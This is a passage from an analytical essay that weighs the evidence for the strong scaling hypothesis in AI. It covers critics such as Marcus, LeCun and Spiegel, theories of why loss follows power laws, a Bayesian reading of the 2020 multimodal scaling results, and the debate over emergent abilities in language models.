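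Marcus reported failures of this general kind in small networks in 1998. In *Breaking news*, he accepts that current models are not lookup tables, but argues that they still generalise within the space of their training examples and have considerable trouble beyond it. He thinks more data helps by enlarging that space, so he expects diminishing returns and a demand for data that eventually exceeds the supply. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he argues that more data won't fix hallucinations, factual errors, bad reasoning or trouble with unusual cases.

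The results from the 2020 mathematics models give some support to both sides. Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain on the harder problems, as Marcus would predict, but larger models did better on those problems too.

The main weakness in Marcus's argument is that nobody can say where the space of training examples ends for a model trained on much of the web. In the sine wave example, that space is an interval on a line. With web data, a critic can explain any success by saying the data contained something similar, and any failure by saying it didn't. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about supporters of scaling therefore applies to Marcus too, unless he names in advance a task that larger models will fail.

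Marcus most recently argues that AI companies have quietly stopped relying on scale. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports an interview, published on 7 November 2026, in which he says that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming and don't want to admit it. He counts this as neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules that he had recommended in 2022. The Argentine news site's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code of more than 500,000 lines became public by mistake in March 2026. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the program carries out actions specified in the model's output.

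If Marcus is right, the success of such products is weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, because scale alone doesn't explain it. However, the number of lines of code doesn't measure how much the code contributes. In the expert systems of the 1980s, hand-written rules held the specialist's knowledge. In the new systems, as Infobae points out, the knowledge comes from the model, and the program around it only handles permissions, tools and memory. Measuring how much each contributes would require running the same program with a weaker model, and the same model with a simpler program.

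### Objections to predicting tokens

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped to found deep learning, rejects next-token prediction as a route to human-like intelligence. He told a Paris audience on 16 September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to it, according to the French magazine Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). In an interview reported by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes them as systems with a gigantic memory and good retrieval that don't invent new solutions.

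Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI. His preferred design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and is meant to predict how the physical world will change. So he objects to predicting the next word, not to prediction in general. He also accepts that machines will probably surpass human intelligence one day, though not within three years.

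Part of his case is a comparison of data, set out in the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two megabytes of visual information reach the brain every second, which comes to around 115 terabytes. By this count the child has learned from more data than the model, though from far less text, which would answer the puzzle that Patel put to Amodei.

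But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, and much of the rest is detail that no model could predict. Henighan and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 6,806 nats for a 32×32 photograph. Children born blind also learn to reason, without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, criticises the training objective more directly in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He argues that training on next-token prediction preserves only the information that helps to predict tokens. If a collection of shortcuts predicts tokens well enough and is easier to learn than a model of the world, the network will probably learn the shortcuts.

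His main example is a Transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position on the board from the network's internal signals, and many people took this as evidence that it had learned a model of the game. Later analysis found that it also used rules such as "if B4 hasn't appeared before A4 in the list, B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. Othello is also an easy case because the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas no written description determines the whole state of a real place such as a kitchen.

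Spiegel suspects that language models turn questions of meaning into questions of grammar. Someone who had never seen a fridge or an apple could still reject "The fridge is in the apple" by putting each noun in its own grammatical category and learning which categories can go inside which. This would take an absurd number of rules, but a network trained on enough text could learn them and would then seem to understand sizes.

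Branwen would reply that a network doesn't have the capacity for an absurd number of rules. Once the data are varied enough, a single idea of size takes up less capacity than a rule for every pair of objects. Spiegel and Branwen agree that a network learns whatever predicts well with the least capacity. They disagree about whether, for real text, that solution is an understanding of the world, and neither can settle that by argument.

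Spiegel also opposes combining good models of text, images and action into a general system, which would be the most direct use of the 2020 result. Such systems usually connect a separate component for each modality through a shared numerical representation. Each component turns that representation into words or pictures in its own way, so a concept can mean different things in different parts of the system. The parts are hard to align because a caption can describe many pictures and an instruction can fit many movements. He instead proposes a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

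He uses Richard Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods which exploit computation beat hand-designed ones, against the people who usually cite it in favour of scale. He argues that dividing experience into text, images and actions is itself a human design, and may not be the right one.

Much depends on what counts as general intelligence. Spiegel includes repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Someone who counts only the work people do at a computer could accept most of his essay and still expect larger models to achieve general intelligence in that sense.

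### Sixty-four coloured squares

Both sides agree that a network learns what reduces its loss on the training data. The October study contains an unusually clear example of how little a network may have to learn to do that.

For photographs shrunk to 8×8 pixels, the fitted entropy, which is the estimated lowest possible loss, is 602 nats per picture. The billion-parameter models of Henighan and colleagues came within a few nats of it. A model that gave every colour value the same probability would have a loss of about 1,065 nats, so the trained models had closed about 99% of the gap between uniform guessing and the estimated minimum. The fitted curve implies that getting within 4 nats of the minimum takes only about one petaflop-day of training, compared with the 3,640 petaflop-days used for GPT-3.

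Henighan and colleagues reported no general skill in these nearly perfect models. They used the 32×32 models for their classification experiment, so the nearly perfect ones were not tested on it, but it is hard to see what general skill a model could learn from 64 squares. To predict the squares well, a network has to learn that neighbouring squares tend to have similar colours, that bright sky tends to be at the top, and many subtler regularities. Learning to read facial expressions would not improve its predictions, because in most of the pictures a face would fill one or two squares at most. The forecaster who knew the exact bias of a coin also reached the lowest possible loss after learning only one number.

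A low loss guarantees only as much understanding as predicting the data requires. The supporters' premise about learning structure may hold for the 8×8 pictures, but there is very little structure behind those pictures to learn. Their argument also needs the premise that the training data contain what a general intelligence has to know, and that knowing it improves prediction.

A defender of scaling can reply that text clearly meets this requirement, since it includes proofs, plans, arguments and car repair instructions. Even GPT-3's loss had shown no clear floor. Larger images also give a model far more to learn than 8×8 thumbnails do. After one petaflop-day of training, the fitted curve for 32×32 images still leaves about 440 nats of reducible loss, a hundred times as much as for 8×8 images. Models trained on 32×32 images also kept getting better at classification after their pixel loss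 seemed to flatten. On this view, the 8×8 results show only that a model stops improving once it has learned everything the data can teach it. These results may even be encouraging, because the power law held almost all the way to the floor.

This reply works less well for video. Henighan and colleagues forecast that a model trained with around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute would come within a few nats of the floor on the last frame of their 16-frame clips. That is less than three times the compute used for GPT-3, although the model would need about 10 trillion parameters. It isn't obvious that such a model would know much about the world. But the frames were only 64×64 pixels, compressed to 256 codes each, and a defender who says that video requires understanding presumably means much longer and sharper video.

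The reply is good, but it makes the case for a general scaling hypothesis depend on what the data contain instead of on the scaling curve. The same formula fits both thumbnails and long captions, so one cannot tell from the fit which of them could teach a network to reason.

### When scaling works

The conditional view is that scaling works if several other conditions are met. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge lists five in an essay of August 2026. He warns that much of the essay is "vibes" and tacit knowledge from training models, so it is better evidence of how practitioners think than of the size of any effect.

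1. **Objective.** Lowering the loss must keep bringing the model closer to the distribution of the data, ideally with no point at which the task is finished.
2. **Data.** The data need almost endless structure that is still learnable, with harder and rarer patterns for each larger model to find.
3. **Architecture.** The network must be able to represent the process that produced the data, and the signals that pass through it during training must neither explode nor die away as it grows.
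4. **Optimiser.** The method for adjusting the parameters must remain stable and keep lowering the loss. Millidge says that simple gradient descent fails here, and that large-scale training became possible only with Adam, a method that adapts the size of its steps to each parameter.
5. **Infrastructure.** Someone needs the computers and software to train at that size, and ways to notice when something is going wrong.

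Millidge compares a model to a telescope, with the number of parameters as the width of the lens and the length of training as the exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail, but only if there is something in the sky to see and the telescope works. The 8×8 pictures don't meet the first condition, because a modest model already captures nearly everything in them.

Next-token prediction meets the condition on objectives very well in his view, since a network can keep lowering the loss only by predicting the data better. Classification is worse, because a network that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore most of the picture. Millidge and Spiegel agree that a network trained on next-token prediction can use shortcuts. But Millidge thinks, more speculatively, that huge datasets make a network less likely to use them, because the same idea appears hundreds of times in different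 words, and learning the idea is easier than learning each version.

Some programming errors do more harm in larger models. If an error leaks a trace of the next token to the model, a small model may lack the capacity to exploit it, so the error does no visible harm. A larger model relies on the leak and stops learning to predict, and its performance collapses without its developers knowing why. Millidge gives ten such ways to fail, and concludes that scaling is "not an operation but a regime". Researchers have to solve enough problems to enter the regime, and the problems get harder as they scale up. He thinks this is why the field took so long to discover scaling, although anyone could have tried a bigger network.

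On this more modest reading of the October study, the common curve shows that combining the Transformer with next-token prediction, already proven on text, also works on images, video and mathematics problems. It doesn't show that any large network would improve in the same way.

Much of this resembles Amodei's list, and the two differ mainly in emphasis. Amodei plays down clever new methods, while Millidge thinks the most important methods are those that remove an obstacle to scaling, because they let models benefit from the growing supply of compute.

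### A model learns its dataset

Millidge's most important qualification is that "the model learns the dataset not necessarily what you want". Companies began by training on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, because it was available, but they wanted a system that could write programs and solve mathematics problems. While models were weak, learning to predict web pages better also made them better at these tasks, since the pages include some code and mathematics. As models improve, better prediction of the web should still make them slightly better at new mathematics, but he expects the gain from further scale to become extremely small.

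A network learns common patterns first, so it will learn the style of internet forums and a lot of celebrity gossip before any serious mathematics. Branwen also expected reasoning to come late, after the memorised facts, and proposed to continue training until the model learned to reason. Millidge would instead change the data so that this happens sooner. He believes that better data explains much of why small recent models beat enormous ones from a few years ago, and that it can therefore be mistaken for progress in AI itself.

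He adds that mathematics isn't especially hard for a network to predict. Good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics than on random web text, because a textbook follows a clear logic while a blogger may mention a friend's name or wander off the subject. This complicates Branwen's idea that the last bits are the deepest. The learnable detail left in web text may include both deep patterns and the habits of particular bloggers, and the loss measures both in the same units.

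Millidge therefore says that clear scaling laws exist only for how the loss on a fixed distribution of training data changes with the size of the model and the amount of that data. People now also speak of scaling data quality, reinforcement learning, and the time a model spends working on an answer. He thinks these bring improvements, but that people borrow the authority of the original laws when they talk about them. He knows of no widely accepted public law for reinforcement learning, and Patel had made the same point to Amodei. Millidge also says that the kind of scaling Kaplan and colleagues described has played a relatively small part in recent progress, and that nobody now trains leading models simply on more of the web.

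This position lies between Branwen's two hypotheses. Under the weak hypothesis, people have to invent one algorithm after another. Millidge thinks that the Transformer and next-token prediction are already close to what is needed for learning from data, but that people still have to supply the skills through the data. Theorems, new cyberattacks and research plans are rare on the web, so companies generate artificial examples or pay specialists to produce examples and write down their reasoning. If every new skill needs this effort, scale alone is not enough, even if no new algorithm is needed. If skills learned from some of these examples carry over to tasks for which nobody prepared examples, the strong hypothesis remains plausible.

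The conditional view is also difficult to refute. When a model stops improving, defenders of the view can always look for an unmet condition. Engineers can check some conditions independently, since unstable signals show up during training. But nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a dataset contains enough learnable structure for a given skill. Engineers usually find out by training a model on it.

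## Would the same power laws appear if the hypothesis were false?

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. If the strong scaling hypothesis is true, similar power laws across images, video, text and mathematics are very likely. Researchers disagree about how likely those power laws would be if the hypothesis were false.

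How much the power laws support the strong hypothesis depends on how likely they would be if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2020 gives the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true and thinks shared power laws have a 95% chance of appearing if it is. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the hypothesis is true in 200, and 190 of those have the power laws. If the power laws also have a 70% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, they appear in 560 of the other 800 worlds. The hypothesis is then true in 190 of the 750 worlds with power laws, or about 25%. If that chance is only 20%, the power laws appear in 160 of the 800, and the hypothesis is true in 190 of 350, or about 54%.

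So the same finding can raise the probability of the hypothesis by five percentage points, if the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, or by thirty-four, if it is 4.75. Nobody can directly measure the chance that the same power laws would appear if the hypothesis were false, but theories of why power laws arise and experiments with very simple learners give some idea of it.

### From small cubes to a power law

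Six months before the October study, Jared Kaplan, who led its data analysis, published an explanation of power laws that doesn't involve intelligence. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a neural network as a way of approximating a smooth function.

Take the temperature in a room, which depends on three coordinates. One way to approximate it is to divide the room into small cubes and store a simple rule for each. In general, the function depends on d quantities, and the argument goes like this:

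1. If each cube has side s, filling the space takes N = s^(−d) cubes. N stands in for the number of parameters.
2. If the model stores one constant per cube, its error inside a cube is roughly proportional to s. If it stores a sloping line or plane instead, the error is proportional to s².
3. The loss is the square of the error, so with sloping pieces it is proportional to s⁴. (The KL divergence behaves the same way when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones.)
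4. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

This is a power law with exponent α ≈ 4/d. In the room, halving the side of the cubes takes eight times as many cubes and cuts the loss to a sixteenth.

To apply this to real data, Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network first reduces each input to a much smaller number of quantities that matter for the task. They call the space of those quantities the data manifold, and d is its dimension. A 32×32 colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs differ in far fewer ways. The theory may also explain why the curves are smooth over a long range. If d is 53, halving the side of the cubes takes 2^53 (about nine million billion) times as many parameters, so over any range that researchers can test, adding parameters makes the cubes only slightly smaller.

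Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights. They varied the number of inputs to the teacher from 2 to 19, and measured d separately, from the distances between the trained networks' internal signals for similar examples. The exponents were very close to 4/d. The trained networks followed the same kind of power law even though a random teacher has no grammar, facts or motives to understand.

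The formula does less well on language. For the smallest version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d to be at least 90, whereas an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower bound on α, since a function with a special structure can be easier to approximate than a typical one. But the 0.076 comes from a fit without an irreducible loss. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fit later language models with an irreducible loss and a model-size exponent of one third, which would imply a dimension of only 12, much further from the estimate of at least 90.

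Brill (2024) raises a more basic objection, that deep networks learn representations as well as approximating functions. A supporter of scaling could add that the cubes apply only after the network has identified the few quantities that matter, and that identifying them from raw pixels or text may be most of what we mean by understanding. That criticism seems right to me if the theory is meant as a full account of learning. But it doesn't support the inference from the curve, because the curve looks the same whether those quantities are people's intentions or the inputs to a random function.

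### Learners that only memorise

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses what may be the simplest learner that shows a power law, a lookup table. The table stores every item it has seen with the right answer, and it makes an error whenever an item is new. An item that makes up one in a million of the data still has a 37% chance of being missing after a million examples.

If all items are equally common, the table's error falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. But words and many other things follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the table's error after n examples falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a at 0.1, the exponent is about 0.09, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found when they gave language models more text. The match may be a coincidence,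 but the table produces this exponent without generalising to items it hasn't seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast between equally common and Zipf-distributed situations, and concludes that the shape of the curve comes from the environment, not the learner.

Other simple learners do generalise, but without learning concepts of their own. A random-feature model transforms its input in many fixed, random ways and adjusts only the weight it gives to each result. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues trained such models on pictures of handwritten digits in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) and found power laws in both the amount of data and the number of features. The exponent depended on how quickly the variation in the data falls off from the main patterns to the finer ones. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully,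 2022) derives scaling laws mathematically for random-feature models, and *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) does so for ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum.

Bahri and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers. Merging the categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but adding noise to the images or switching datasets changed them a lot. So the exponent seems to depend far more on the images than on how finely the network has to classify them.

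LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, have nearly the same exponent as Transformers on text, with a somewhat higher loss at every size. They are a weaker example than a lookup table, which nobody expects to become intelligent, because someone who believes in scale might expect a large enough LSTM to do so.

But power laws are not inevitable. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews research on standard classifiers and regression methods, and finds that many improve along a power law or an exponential, some get worse with more data, and no single form fits them all. Hutter points out that standard models with a fixed number of parameters have learning curves with exponents of one half or one, much steeper than those of large networks. He conjectures that the shallow slopes require data of unbounded complexity. If he is right, the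 2020 curves are evidence that text and pictures always contain more to learn, which is one of Millidge's conditions for scaling to work.

### Scaling laws on random walks

Until recently, most theories had to assume a power law somewhere in the data to derive one in the loss. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) sum this up in *A Tale of Tails* as "heavy tail in, power scaling law out". A supporter of the hypothesis could then argue that understanding comes from learning the long tail of rare things.

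Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used data in which nothing follows a power law. They made a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links, and recorded walks that moved along the links, choosing each step at random. They trained small two-layer Transformers on these walks to predict the next point. The points all appear about equally often, and the only thing to learn is which points are linked.

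The loss still followed a power law plus a constant. In every experiment that varied the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than an exponential curve's. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the fits for random walks are nearly as good as those for natural language, and sometimes better. The exponents averaged about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size, larger than those usually reported for language, but the October finding was about a common form, which doesn't require the exponents to match.

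The same researchers also found that a two-layer Transformer with a context of only 100 tokens can reproduce the known scaling laws for language. A hundred tokens is well under a page of text, so the model couldn't follow an argument that runs over several pages.

Theorists still disagree about where the exponents come from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate them from measurements of how quickly the correlation between two tokens in the text fades with distance and how much each extra token of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matches the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models as the amount of data grows. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from another statistic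 of language, the frequencies of words.

Liu and Gore think the exponents come mainly from the network. In their account, the reducible loss has three parts. One falls as training time to the power −1/3 because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Another is inversely proportional to the network's width, because a wider network has more room to keep its concepts apart. The third is inversely proportional to its depth, because the layers average out each other's errors. Together these give an exponent for compute of one sixth, or about 0.17, which is close to the October figures for mathematics and 16×16 images but well above the 0.10 for 32×32 images. The exponent for the same photographs changed with their resolution, which is easier to explain if the exponent comes from the data. Liu and Gore make their claim only for language models and say it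 needs more verification.

These explanations can't all be right, but none of them requires the network to be approaching general intelligence. Researchers devised most of them after seeing the curves, and a theory built to produce a power law is weak evidence that anyone should have expected one. The experiments with random teachers and random walks are stronger evidence, because the power laws could have failed to appear.

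### Four kinds of data, one method

The October study extended the work on text to images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics. If each is a separate test, the evidence is stronger than in the first calculation. Suppose each power law has a 95% chance of appearing if the strong hypothesis is true and a 70% chance if it is false, and the four results are independent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.36 to the fourth power, or 3.4, and the 20% prior rises to about 46%. If the four power laws would always appear or fail to appear together, it rises only to 25%.

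The results for the four kinds of data were far from independent. Henighan and colleagues describe their mathematics, image and video models as essentially identical except for the length of the context. One laboratory trained all the models, counted their parameters in the same way and fitted the same formula to their results. Three of the four kinds of data also consist largely of pictures, so only mathematics has little in common with the others.

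Hestness and colleagues found power laws in 2017 using other networks in another laboratory, which makes it less likely that the power laws were an artefact of OpenAI's methods. In April 2020, Sharma and Kaplan's abstract stated that the power law held for "a wide variety of data modalities". Anyone who had read these papers should already have expected similar results in October, whatever they thought about general intelligence, so the October result is less informative.

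### The exponent that surprised the researchers

Henighan and colleagues were more surprised by the shared exponent of about 0.7, which relates the best model size to compute, than by the common form of the curves. Their fitted values ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. At an exponent of 0.7, the best model for a thousand times as much compute is about 126 times larger and is trained on only about eight times as much data.

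A shared exponent is stronger evidence than a shared curve shape, because there are many more ways for it not to match. But in 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the exponent for language to about 0.5, which means that with a thousand times as much compute, the model should be about 32 times larger and trained on about 32 times as much data. Liu and Gore reanalysed those results, along with a separately designed family of models called Farseer, and found that an exponent of 0.5 fits both.

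Barkeshli and colleagues confirm Pearce and Song's explanation that the gap between the two figures depends on which parameters researchers count. The 2020 studies left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These make up a larger share of small models than of large ones. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it does.

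Henighan and colleagues used the same count for every kind of data. An image model needs few embeddings for its 256 colour values, but it also has embeddings for positions. A 32×32 image has 3,072 positions, so even at four numbers per position, these embeddings would outnumber the 10,000 other parameters in the smallest models. The same kind of bias could therefore have affected the image results, though the sources here don't include a recount.

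If a recount left the other domains near 0.7, language would no longer match them, and the exponent would not be universal. If it brought them all down to 0.5, the original agreement would have come from a shared error. Agreement at 0.5 would also be unsurprising. When adding parameters and adding data reduce the loss at the same rate, it is best to increase both equally. Compute is roughly proportional to their product, so each grows as the square root of compute. In the theory of the data manifold, both rates depend on the same dimension d, which cancels out, so images and mathematics could have very different dimensions and still share an exponent of 0.5.

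In the October paper itself, Henighan and colleagues noticed that if they extended their curves far enough, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss possible with the corresponding amount of data. That is impossible, so at least one of the trends had to break down. Changing the model-size exponent by 5% greatly shifted the point where the curves crossed. A smaller exponent would probably postpone the crossing or remove it, because the amount of data would then grow faster with compute.

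### What the result ruled out

A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that all this is hindsight. Before 2020, many people expected scaling to run out early or to work only for language, and the October result counts against several of their views:

- **Text is a special case.** People have already put their knowledge into words, so a network can pick it up from text but not from raw pixels.
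- **Each kind of data needs its own design.** Images need a network built around the layout of a picture, and mathematics needs one built for symbols.
- **The curves soon flatten.** Networks quickly learn the simple patterns, after which extra size brings almost nothing.
- **Large networks overfit.** Beyond some size, a network memorises its training data and does worse on anything new.

Few people had published forecasts, so it is hard to know how many held each view or how firmly. But the views were reasonable, and the result could have confirmed them. On 8×8 images, the power law continued until almost no reducible loss remained. The belief that each kind of data needs its own design now looks much less plausible, and it was part of the case for the weak hypothesis as Branwen described it.

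The defender is right that the result ruled something out. How much this supports the strong hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person took seriously beforehand. The table compares two people who both start by giving the strong hypothesis a 20% probability. It divides the alternatives into two groups, and the numbers are again invented.

| View | Chance of common power laws | Person who expected the curves to carry over: before → after | Person who expected them to fail: before → after |
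|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hypothesis | 95% | 20% → 25% | 20% → 54% |
| Prediction scales on all data, but general intelligence needs more inventions | 90% | 60% → 72% | 10% → 26% |
| Scaling flattens early or fails outside text | 10% | 20% → 3% | 70% → 20% |

These are the same two answers as before, 25% and 54%. The 70% and 20% from the first calculation are averages over the two alternatives, weighted by how seriously each person took them. Someone who was nearly sure that scaling would fail outside text should have changed their mind a lot in October 2020, but someone who knew Baidu's results and the conjecture by Kaplan and colleagues had much less reason to.

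For a well-informed reader in October 2020, 70% therefore seems much closer to the truth than 20%, and it may be too low. If the figure were 90%, the probability of the strong hypothesis would rise only from 20% to about 21%.

For both people, the result barely changes how probable the strong hypothesis is relative to the weak hypothesis that more inventions are needed. The likelihood ratio between the two is 95 to 90, or about 1.06. Both hypotheses become more probable, while the view that scaling fails becomes less probable. Even the person who expected the curves to carry over ends up more confident than before that inventions are needed. Separating the two hypotheses would require an observation on which their predictions differ more, such as whether a larger model gains a skill that, under the weak hypothesis, someone must first invent a way to build.

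## Does a lower loss bring new skills in language models?

Most of the evidence on whether larger models gain skills that nobody built into them comes from language models, because researchers can compare many of them on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They have mostly studied a narrower question, which is how well a model's loss predicts what it can do. Loss seems to predict this fairly well for models trained on the same text, but it is a much weaker guide for models trained on different text.

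### Sudden abilities, smooth losses

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On such a task, models score no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. The overall loss, however, fell smoothly with scale. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Their appendix lists 137 of them, according to the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

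Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each answer on a test is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the answers right. Raising its accuracy per token by eight percentage points, to 98%, raises its score by 47 points, to 82%.

The same thing happens if we start from the loss. A model with a loss of L nats on each token of an n-token answer produces the whole answer with probability e^(−nL). In the table below, the loss halves at every step, as it would under a power law with no constant term if each model were larger than the last by the same factor.

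| Loss per answer token (nats) | Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

Judging by the last column alone, the first two models lack the ability and the last two have it. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities are a mirage of this kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

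The abilities are real even if this argument about prediction is correct. A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so a model that starts getting all ten right has become useful. But if the argument holds for most tasks, someone with the right metric could have predicted the improvement.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models improved only once their pretraining loss (their loss on the general text they learn from) had fallen below a threshold. The same threshold appeared with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. This helps the case for scaling because it ties abilities to the loss, but forecasters can't predict such an ability by extrapolating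 from models whose loss is still above the threshold.

### When the loss itself jumps

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of metrics by looking only at the loss. They chose ten tasks with well-known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers or finding the shortest path through a network. They trained Transformers on one task at a time, measured the loss only on the answers, and searched for the best model at each compute budget.

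On six of the ten tasks, the best loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped steeply. For addition, it stayed roughly constant and then fell almost to zero.

The models were learning something useful during the flat phase. Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the steps of the standard algorithm from the network's internal signals. One step is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column, and the probes could detect some carries before the loss began to fall. When the researchers erased the carry from a model that could add 16-bit numbers, its loss rose from under a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. However, many of the features that appeared early faded after the loss dropped, so the finished model may represent some steps differently.

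This is a problem for anyone who uses the loss to track what a model has learned. The mathematics models of Henighan and colleagues still improved smoothly. One likely reason is that they trained on many kinds of problem at several levels of difficulty, and an average over many separate jumps can look like a smooth curve.

### How many jumps make a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They make three assumptions:

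1. Predicting text depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. The k-th quantum on the list has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

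Suppose that a missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss each time it is needed. The reducible loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is then proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it hasn't learned. These frequencies are proportional to k^(−(α+1)), which sums to roughly n^(−α)/α from n onwards, so the reducible loss falls as n^(−α). If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the reducible loss is a power law in model size with exponent α.

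The derivation closely resembles Hutter's for the lookup table, but a quantum can be either a memorised fact or a procedure such as addition.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contain an odd or an even number of ones. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. As they added parameters or data, the average loss fell roughly along a power law, but the network typically failed at a given subtask below a certain scale and solved it above that scale.

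With these settings, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. A network that goes from guessing on the hundredth subtask to solving it perfectly therefore lowers its average loss by only about 0.05% of the starting value, which would be too small to see on a graph.

Real text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens. The six smaller models gave an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found, but the largest did not follow the same trend and they left it out of the fit. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. This may be true, but the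 suggestion makes the theory harder to refute, because one can explain any smooth curve by assuming enough quanta.

Other evidence is also mixed. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the idea of sudden learning. It reports that altering a few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pick out relevant earlier tokens, brought out capabilities before they would have appeared naturally.

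If Michaud and colleagues are right, the loss can keep falling as predicted as long as the model has anything left to learn, whether that is how to find an error in a proof or the postcodes of small towns. The loss curve doesn't show which of these the model will learn next.

### From a lower loss to understanding

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal assume that the scaling law for loss holds and try to derive from it that skills improve.

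They start by asking why a model's behaviour changes so much when ten times as much data barely changes its loss. The reason is that most of the loss is the entropy of the text. In the version of the Chinchilla law they use, this entropy is a constant 1.61, and the part of the loss due to limited data falls from about 0.34 to 0.18 when the data grow from 100 billion to a trillion tokens. For a very large model, the total loss falls by only about 8%, but the part above the entropy nearly halves.

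Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings add to this excess. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any reader knows that "they" means the councilmen, so the question of who feared violence has no entropy. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common, and a model that can't resolve them will also mispredict the text that follows. As the excess shrinks, the model can make fewer such errors.

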